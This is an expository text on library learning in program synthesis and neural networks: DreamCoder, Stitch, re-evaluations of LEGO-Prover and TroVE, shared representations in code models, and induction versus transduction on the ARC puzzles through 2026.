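Their example has three programs, which contain 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 3 + x × (2 + 1). All three fit the pattern 3 + α × β. If we count only symbols, each call saves two by replacing "3", "+" and "×" with a single name. The pattern has five symbols, so defining it first gives a net saving at the third use, of one symbol.

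The new operation also changes what the synthesiser predicts on later problems. In the three-bit problem, adding XOR to the library makes parity tie with three-way OR as the smallest program that fits the examples. Two synthesisers with the same original grammar, four examples and preference for small programs can therefore give different outputs for input 110, because only one has solved parity problems before.

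A larger library also gives the search more choices at every step. Suppose a grammar has ten choices per step and a task needs eight steps, which makes 100 million candidates. Adding five operations raises the choices per step to 15. If the new operations reduce the task to four steps, there are only about 51,000 candidates. But a task that still needs eight steps now has about 2.6 billion, 26 times as many.

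### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) learns a library of operations and trains a neural network to choose among them. It typically works through 100 to 200 tasks in repeated cycles of three phases.

In the first phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks. It tries them in order of the probability that the neural network gives them, and keeps up to five solutions per task. In the second phase, it looks for the library $L$ that minimises

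$$-\log_2 P(L) \;-\; \sum_{x} \max_{\rho}\, \log_2\bigl[P(x \mid \rho)\,P(\rho \mid L)\bigr],$$

where $x$ runs over the tasks and $\rho$ over different ways of writing the solutions found for each. The first term is the length of the library in bits. The second adds up the lengths of the programs, plus any bits needed to describe data that a program doesn't fully determine.

Programs often share structure that is visible only after they are rewritten. For example, DreamCoder used very basic operations to write one recursive program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number. There were about $10^{14}$ ways to rewrite these programs within the limits that Ellis and colleagues set, and a version space with a million nodes represented them all. From this version space, DreamCoder extracted "map", a standard operation that applies any given function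 to each element of a list.

The third phase trains the neural network to predict from a task's examples which operations the solution uses. Half of the training data comes from tasks already solved. For the other half, DreamCoder writes random programs with its current library, runs them to produce new tasks, and solves those. As the library improves, the random programs become more interesting and train the network better. The library shortens solutions, and the network leaves fewer choices worth trying at each step.

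On list problems, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest element, then used that to find the $n$th largest, and finally used that to sort. The sorting program has five function calls, but it would have 32 if written in the original operations. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than $10^{72}$ years to find the longer version.

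DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a synthesis competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. The library and the neural network both contributed to this improvement. Ellis and colleagues tested versions of the system without one or the other, and a version that stored whole solutions without looking for shared parts. The full system solved the most unseen tasks in every domain. It solved nearly all the tasks that involved drawing pictures or building block towers, while no alternative solved more than 60%.

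Extracting the library was slow, however. Stitch, a system by Bowers and colleagues, does this step 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and with about a hundredth of the memory. It starts from a pattern with gaps, such as 3 + ?, and fills them in one at a time. Filling a gap never adds places where the pattern fits, so the total size of the matching fragments is an upper limit on what any completed version could save. Stitch drops a pattern when this limit falls below the best saving found so far.

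On eight collections of 250 longer programs, Stitch's libraries made unseen programs 2.6 to 11.6 times shorter, nearly as large a reduction as on the programs it had learned from. DreamCoder's method couldn't extract a single operation from any of these collections. But Stitch on its own can't find patterns that appear only after rewriting, such as the doubling in both 2 × 8 and 7 × 2, so Bowers and colleagues suggest a small amount of rewriting first.

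### Libraries that language models barely reuse

Some systems have a language model write its own library. LEGO-Prover writes lemmas, which are small proved statements, to help it produce computer-checked proofs. TroVE writes Python functions for solving mathematics problems. Their developers reported better results than the same models achieved without a library.

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether the library-learning systems LEGO-Prover and TroVE reused what they had stored. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs, and exactly one appeared word for word in two proofs. In a rerun of TroVE on 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused library functions three times, and those functions tested for prime numbers and perfect squares.

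Disabling reuse did little harm to LEGO-Prover or TroVE. LEGO-Prover solved one fewer of 12 problems when each problem had its own library. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects tested, though the difference was statistically significant in only two.

The reported gains seem to have come mostly from extra computation. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), the same researchers compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler method that asks the model for a proof directly. Each of LEGO-Prover's attempts cost six to 14 times as much:

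| Model | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all problems | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% of the problems | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% of the problems | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, found the same for TroVE. Its developers had reported 20% accuracy with the library and 12% without it. With a programming error in TroVE corrected and 15 attempts per question in both conditions, accuracy was 25% with the library and 24% without it.

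DreamCoder would have rejected most of these lemmas, because defining a fragment that appears in only one program normally adds more length than it saves. There may also have been little reusable code left for a library to add. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE are too varied, and that Python's standard libraries already contain the common parts. All the models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about what current models could do with a library.

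### The reward for sharing in a network

DreamCoder minimises the length of its library and programs, so removing a duplicate directly improves its objective. Network training has no equivalent objective. The loss is the same whether a network computes a useful quantity once or fifty times, so training favours sharing only if something other than the loss happens to encourage it.

Weight decay does so to some extent. Suppose two later units both need the value of $x$, which is never negative, and an ordinary unit passes it on. If one such unit serves both, with an incoming weight $s$ and two outgoing weights $1/s$, the squared norm is

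$$s^2 + \frac{2}{s^2} \ge 2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83 .$$

If each later unit has its own supplier, each supplier adds at least 2 to the weight penalty, for a total of at least 4. Weight decay therefore favours the shared unit.

It doesn't penalise copies as such, though. We could split the shared unit into two identical ones, each serving both later units, and divide all their weights by $\sqrt{2}$. The network would compute the same function with the same squared norm of 2.83, whereas a synthesiser would penalise the second copy in full.

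Gradient descent can also gradually turn two separate components into shared ones if both compute exactly the same thing. Each later unit shifts some of its weight from one component to the other, and the weight norm falls throughout. But if the components are two rough rules for addition that work on different ranges of numbers, mixing them changes the network's answers. The loss may then rise by more than the norm penalty falls, in which case the two rules stay separate.

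### Evidence that language models share computations

Llama-3.1-8B reuses the same base-10 addition for months, weekdays and hours. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, looked for similar reuse in models that write code. A function such as summing a number's digits can be written in Python, Java or Haskell, and they asked whether a model represents the function separately from the programming language.

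The researchers first needed to find where a model stores this information. Every prompt described a task and ended with the same few words. After the model had read the whole prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the description, so that it could use only the internal state stored at those final words. Of the 26 models tested, the strongest at coding could still write many of the programs.

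They could then edit that state. To change a request for the sum of the digits into a request for their product, they recorded the difference between the states for the two tasks in other programming languages, averaged it, and added it to the state for the language in question. If the model represents functions separately from languages, the same difference should work everywhere:

$$Z(\text{product, Java}) - Z(\text{sum, Java}) \approx Z(\text{product, Haskell}) - Z(\text{sum, Haskell}),$$

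where $Z$ is the stored state.

In four recent models, edits from other languages generally worked almost as well as edits from the same language. Christensen and colleagues could also start from a prompt that named neither a function nor a language, add one edit for each, and get a correct program. Adding a third edit, to choose between a loop and recursion, worked much less reliably. The edits had no such effect on Pythia-6.9b, an older model with little training on code.

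The state also contained more than a label for the task. A loop-use edit taken from Haskell made a model write Java in a typical Haskell style, so the separation between languages and strategies is only approximate. The main tests covered just four functions, all of which the models could already write from the stored state alone. The prompts also described each function in identical words.

These experiments are good evidence that different languages share a representation, but weaker evidence that the same weights compute the function in all of them. Damaging the weights would test the second claim more directly. If a single component computes digit sums, disabling it should harm digit sums in every language and leave other functions intact.

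Christensen and colleagues think sharing arises when training data combine the same mechanisms in many ways, because representing a function once takes up less of the network's internal state than representing it separately for each language. They tested this by training small transformers on artificial data with three "functions" and eight "languages". Combined edits worked 99% of the time in a transformer whose attention reached back only eight positions, but 9% of the time in one whose attention covered all earlier positions, although it predicted the data equally well. The second transformer may have had a shared representation elsewhere, since it always had access to the original description and didn't need to store a summary where the researchers were looking.

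### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce the opposite of a library, which they call a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network has several separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. They compare it to spaghetti code, full of copied and slightly altered passages.

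Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small network drew each image by computing each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. The site showed 15 images at a time, visitors picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and occasionally added units. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

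Kumar and colleagues kept the architecture of the evolved skull network, reset its weights to random values, and trained it by SGD to reproduce the picture. The trained network's picture looked identical. Because the network's only input is a position, they could also draw each unit's output as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later units add features such as the eyes and mouth to both sides at once. None of the trained network's 12 layers before the output shows this symmetry.

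Changing a single weight in the evolved network opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight change tested distorted the picture without any recognisable meaning. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but different under intervention.

Kumar and colleagues report similar results when they examined combinations of units and when they moved the weights in random directions. This is their answer to the objection that the trained network might have tidy features spread across combinations of units, which looking at single units would miss. They also argue that a network's internals matter even if its picture is right, because the internals determine what it can learn next. Changing a weight or two in the evolved network can produce a new face.

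The comparison favours the evolved network in one respect. Picbreeder's visitors chose among pictures produced by small changes to a network, so networks whose small changes gave sensible pictures had an advantage, and changing single weights tests almost the same property. The trained network was given the correct colour of every pixel, so symmetry couldn't help it predict anything new. A synthesiser biased towards short programs would still have used the symmetry, because drawing one half and mirroring it takes less code than drawing both.

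Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning contributes more to bloated networks than gradient descent does. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley (a co-author of the skull study) gave an evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and it also produced bloated networks. The skull's ancestors first became symmetric, then looked like faces, and then like skulls. DreamCoder learned to sort in a similar way, by building on operations it had learned for easier tasks. A language model, in contrast, is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop separate arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use.

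Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Two separate adding mechanisms would explain this, but so would a single mechanism that received a wrong number in the second case. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-4, which didn't make this mistake, may have merged the mechanisms or learned more cases.

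They also accept that more varied data might help, and propose training one network to draw many skulls. This experiment would connect their results with those on code, where the same functions appear in many languages. If Christensen and colleagues' explanation is right, symmetry should move to earlier layers as the number of skulls grows.

### Building reuse into a network

Engineers can also choose explicitly which parts to reuse, usually by keeping the first few layers of a trained network and training the rest on a new task. *HOUDINI* (Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2018) uses a program synthesiser to make this choice. The synthesiser writes short programs that combine small networks from a library, and gradient descent trains any new parts. After each task, the system freezes the networks in the best program and adds them to the library. Later programs can reuse networks for whole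 skills, such as recognising a digit, or leave them out when they don't help.

In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to get a network to discover reusable operations by itself. Their system, NEO, receives pairs of pictures from before and after a hidden sequence of changes. In the simplest version, an object on a grid moves up to three steps. NEO explains each pair by choosing operations from a learned list and applying them one at a time. Some moves never occur alone in the training data, so NEO can learn them only by breaking down longer sequences.

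NEO was trained on a third of the possible sequences, then tested on new ones. It inferred a program from one pair and applied it correctly to another in 93% of cases, and in 85% of cases for longer sequences of up to eight steps. A network that represented each whole change as a single item from a learned list scored 98% on familiar sequences and zero on new ones.

NEO chooses the program length $k$ that minimises $\lambda^k$ times the remaining error, so a $\lambda$ above 1 favours short programs. When $\lambda$ was raised to 1.2 and NEO had room for 36 operations, it began to store combinations such as "left, then down" as single operations, and its success on new sequences fell from 98% to 16%. Long programs were penalised but extra operations were not, which favoured memorising whole sequences. DreamCoder avoids this by also penalising the size of the library.

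NEO also found all the basic moves with $\lambda = 0.8$, which favours longer programs, so a preference for short programs can't be the main reason for its success. The rule that every intermediate state must correspond to a valid picture mattered more, since NEO failed completely without it.

### Pretraining as a learned prior

Training on many tasks can give a network a useful prior for the next one, whether or not it stores shared parts neatly. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks to predict as Solomonoff induction does. They ran random bits as programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict each symbol of a program's output from the symbols before it.

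The method works because random bits produce each program with a probability equal to its weight in Solomonoff's prior. Suppose 90% of the training sequences that start with 0110 continue with a 1. The network's loss is lowest if it gives the 1 a probability of 90%, which is also the average prediction of all the programs whose output starts with 0110, weighted by the prior. The network can learn this probability from the programs' outputs alone.

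Grau-Moya and colleagues have to limit the programs' length, running time and output length. They prove that the frequencies in the resulting data approach Solomonoff's predictions as these limits and the number of samples grow. A network will match those frequencies only if its architecture can represent them and training finds the right weights, and the proof guarantees neither.

Larger networks did better in the experiments. Large transformers trained on the outputs of random programs carried over some of what they learned to other kinds of sequence. Large transformers and LSTMs predicted about as well as possible on sequences where each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones.

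The same recipe can teach a network any prior that one can sample from. For the three-bit problem, one could draw programs of up to five nodes uniformly at random and train a network to predict their outputs on new inputs after seeing some examples. Given the four examples, the ideal network would assign probability 1/2 to a 1 on input 110 if the grammar includes XOR, as the Bayesian learner does, and probability 1 if it doesn't. The architecture could be the same in both cases, because the training tasks would set the network's prior, as the grammar does for the Bayesian learner.

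In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used this approach to give a neural network the prior of a Bayesian model that learns artificial languages from a few examples. They called the method inductive bias distillation.

Such training rewards only correct predictions. A network that had learned XOR separately for fifty kinds of task could reach the same loss as one that had learned it once and reused it. The difference might appear only when a new kind of task needed XOR.

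## Models that write a program and models that answer directly

The networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on the outputs of random programs predict each symbol directly, without writing a program. One could instead train a network to write a program, then run that program and use its output as the prediction. Researchers call the direct approach transduction and the program-writing approach induction. Both approaches can use a neural network, so one can test whether having to write an explicit program changes which problems a network solves.

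### Colouring the boxes

Much of the evidence comes from ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle gives usually two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. It usually gets two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right.

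Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, discuss a puzzle that they call "Color the Boxes". Two light blue rows and two light blue columns divide a black grid into nine boxes. The output keeps the lines and colours the boxes like this:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Black | Red | Black |
| Middle | Yellow | Magenta | Green |
| Bottom | Black | Blue | Black |

The lines are in different places in different grids, so the solver can't simply copy an earlier output. A solver that uses induction might write this program:

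```
r1, r2 = the two light blue rows
c1, c2 = the two light blue columns
for each black cell in row r, column c:
    if c1 < c < c2 and r < r1:        colour it red
    if c1 < c < c2 and r > r2:        colour it blue
    if r1 < r < r2 and c < c1:        colour it yellow
    if r1 < r < r2 and c > c2:        colour it green
    if r1 < r < r2 and c1 < c < c2:   colour it magenta
```

A solver that uses transduction reads the examples and the new grid, then outputs the colour of each cell. Its internal computation may resemble this program or be quite different.

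### One network trained in two ways

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Li, Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same network and the same training puzzles. For each of 100 ARC puzzles, they wrote a Python program that solves it and a second program that generates suitable input grids. They then used language models to vary and recombine these programs, making 100,000 new puzzles with known solutions.

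Both solvers were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which had already been trained on source code. One copy was trained to predict the program from a puzzle's examples, and the other to predict the output grid. For each test puzzle, the first copy generated 2,048 programs. The system ran them on the example inputs, discarded those that gave a wrong output, and took its answer from the rest. The second copy gave the grids to which it assigned the highest probability. A combined system used the programs if any of them fitted the examples, and the direct answer otherwise.

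They tested the solvers on 400 new puzzles, with two sets of training data that differed in which model wrote the puzzle descriptions:

| Model that described the training puzzles | Writing programs | Answering directly | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |

The two approaches solved mostly different puzzles. In the first row, the separate scores add up to 24.6%, but the combined system solved 19.5%, so at most about 5% of the puzzles were solved both ways. That is less than half of what either solver managed. To check whether the difference was due to luck, Li and colleagues trained many copies with different random seeds. Copies tended to solve the same puzzles only when they were of the same kind.

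They also tested later versions of the solvers on ConceptARC, a collection of similar puzzles sorted by concept. Writing programs worked better for counting, and answering directly worked better for perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. Programs are also good at combining several operations, but this matters little on ConceptARC because each puzzle illustrates a single concept.

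Both kinds of solver did better than people on the puzzles people find hardest and worse on the ones people find easiest. A rule that can be written as a short Python program isn't necessarily simple for a person, and many rules that people see at once are awkward to write in Python.

### What checking is worth

A solver can check a program by running it on the example inputs, whose correct outputs are known. A direct answer can't be checked this way because it is a single grid for an input whose correct output the solver doesn't have. The solver could hide an example and test whether the network predicts it, but the network might still use a different rule on the new grid, whereas a program runs the same code on every input.

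Being able to check makes it worthwhile to guess many times. If each attempt has probability $p$ of being a correct program, the chance that at least one of $B$ independent attempts is correct is

$$1 - (1-p)^B .$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, this is 32% for 384 attempts and practically 100% for 20,000. Repeated direct answers help much less. If the network gives the right grid once in a thousand attempts and a particular wrong grid half the time, the right one will probably be among 20,000 answers, but there is no way to tell which one it is.

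Extra computation for direct answers is therefore better used to improve the prediction itself. Li and colleagues did this in two ways when they scaled up to 400,000 training puzzles. In test-time training, they continued to train the network on the examples in the new puzzles. They also presented each puzzle in several equivalent forms and chose the answer that was most probable across all of them. Together, these methods raised the score for direct answers from 29.1% to 43%.

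The program-writing model scored 38% when it wrote 20,000 programs per puzzle and took a majority vote among those that fit the data. A version that used less computation, writing fewer than 400 programs, scored only 14%, while a low-computation version of the direct-answering model scored 32%. Which approach looks better depends heavily on how much computation each one gets. The combined system scored 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2% in a separate study, though the best people scored about 98%.

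A program can fit all the examples and still be wrong. If the middle box in "Color the Boxes" happened to be the largest in every example, a program that coloured the largest box magenta would also fit. About 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples gave a wrong answer on the new grid. On about half of the puzzles with such programs, most of the fitting programs were still right, so a vote among them would have corrected the mistake.

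This 9% is low, given how many Python programs fit a few grids and fail on the next one. Training on human-written code and on variations of 100 hand-written solutions strongly biased the network toward the kind of rule that puzzle designers use. The learned ranking had a similar effect for spreadsheet programs.

### The same puzzles but different information

Both solvers were networks trained by gradient descent from the same starting point, so the architecture can't explain why they solved different puzzles. Li and colleagues note that in theory the difference should disappear with unlimited training data, because a transformer can approximate any function. With limited data, whether a network has to write a program or answer directly seems to affect which rules it generalises.

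That may have causes other than a preference among rules that both networks could learn equally well. Training gave the program writer the correct program for every puzzle, but gave the other network only the correct grid. A Python loop can also run for more steps than a transformer has layers, which may be why direct answering is worse at counting. The program writer could also check its guesses against the examples.

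The experiment also doesn't show whether the direct answers come from something like a program inside the network. Python programs generated the training grids, so the network could have lowered its loss either by imitating those programs or by learning a collection of heuristics that covers common cases. Distinguishing between these would require the kind of intervention that Nanda and colleagues used on modular addition. The experiment also isn't good evidence about which solutions gradient descent tends to find by itself, because both networks had learned from enormous amounts of text and code before they trained on puzzles.

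### One puzzle and no pretraining

Liao and Gu removed the pretraining altogether. Their system, CompressARC, starts a small network of 76,000 weights from random values for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. It uses a form of two-part description, in which the network turns a random input $z$ into probabilities for the colour of every cell in the puzzle. To reproduce the puzzle exactly, one needs to specify $z$ and then correct the cells that the network gets wrong. The training loss approximates the number of bits this takes:

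$$L = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\Vert\,N(0,I)\bigr) + \text{cross-entropy on the known grids}.$$

The first term is the description length added by choosing $z$ from a learned distribution instead of from standard random noise, and the second is the length added by the corrections. The missing output grid adds nothing to the second term, so the network can fill it with anything. If the shortest description of the known grids captures the rule, the network should fill the missing grid according to that rule.

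CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 ARC evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each. A U-Net, a standard image network, solved 0.75% when trained only on each puzzle's own examples. An earlier program search, which tried rules by brute force, scored 40%, but on a different set of puzzles.

After 50 steps of gradient descent on "Color the Boxes", the network had copied the light blue lines. By step 200 it was producing patches of colour that stopped at the lines, with black corners. By step 350 it had coloured the boxes on the four sides correctly, and the magenta centre came later. When training finished, only four of the 18 parts of $z$ still carried information. They included the positions of the lines in each grid and a table matching four directions to four colours. These closely resemble the variables and colour rules in the program above.

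The compression objective can't be the whole reason for this. The loss doesn't count the network's 76,000 weights, which could store many memorised cells, since a full 30 by 30 grid takes at most about 3,000 bits to write down. The architecture prevents much of this memorisation because it treats all colours, orientations and examples alike. The weights alone therefore can't make the top box red and the bottom one blue, so that information has to go into $z$, where the loss counts it.

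Liao and Gu designed these layers by hand for ARC, including operations that shift a pattern by one cell or extend it in a straight line. This is the same kind of work as designing a synthesiser's grammar. CompressARC is good evidence that gradient descent can find a general rule from a few examples when the architecture gives such rules short descriptions, as it did in the learned language of Macfarlane and colleagues, but not that ordinary networks do so. The U-Net failed almost completely, but it lacked both the special architecture and the compression objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Training CompressARC's network without the first term of the loss could show this.

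Later systems used more data than a single puzzle but still avoided pretraining on text. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on ARC puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles. The model answers directly. It solved 44% of the original puzzles but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. CompressARC solved about 4% of the harder set, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

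### ARC at the end of 2026

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reported that the best systems using only one of the two approaches scored about 40%, and that every leading entry combined them. Scores have risen enormously since then, and there are now three versions of the benchmark:

| Version | Task | Best commercial model | Best offline competition entry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | The original puzzles | 98.5% (several models) | – |
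| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder puzzles of the same kind | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | 100% (GPT-6.2) | 72.56% |

The scores for commercial models come from ARC Prize's results up to 20 November, and the competition scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 a year earlier was 24.03%.

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how much it can remember. GPT-6.2 scored 100% when it kept its earlier reasoning between moves, but 70.3% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard set-up, at 81.2%. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long histories tripled GPT-5.6's score.

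At least one top competition system uses both approaches on the same puzzle. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of a language model separately write and test programs. Another stage then inspects their solutions and can revise the output grids directly, so the final answer may differ from every program's output.

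The scores of commercial models on the first two versions don't show whether the models wrote programs. These models usually reason in text before they answer, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) suggests that such reasoning can be seen as a program in natural language. A model can state a rule in words, apply it to the examples, notice that it fails and try another. This gives it some of the benefit of checking, but unlike a Python interpreter, it may apply its rule incorrectly.

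Explicit rules are easier to see in ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover both the rules and the goal of a game by acting. Greg Kamradt reports in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2, wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and developed its own shorthand language to keep track of the game and plan moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Tycho, a system listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, can build a runnable model of a game and test it before using it to plan. It scored 100% on the public games. Writing down the rules is especially useful in these games because every move gives another example to check them against.

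It is harder to tell whether the two approaches still solve different puzzles. If two systems each solve 95% of a set, they must have at least 90% of the set in common, so the best systems have little room to differ on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Weaker systems still complement each other. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program search with no neural network, which scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won in 2025, and the pair scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. They report that this was better than either system alone, though still far below the best systems of 2026.
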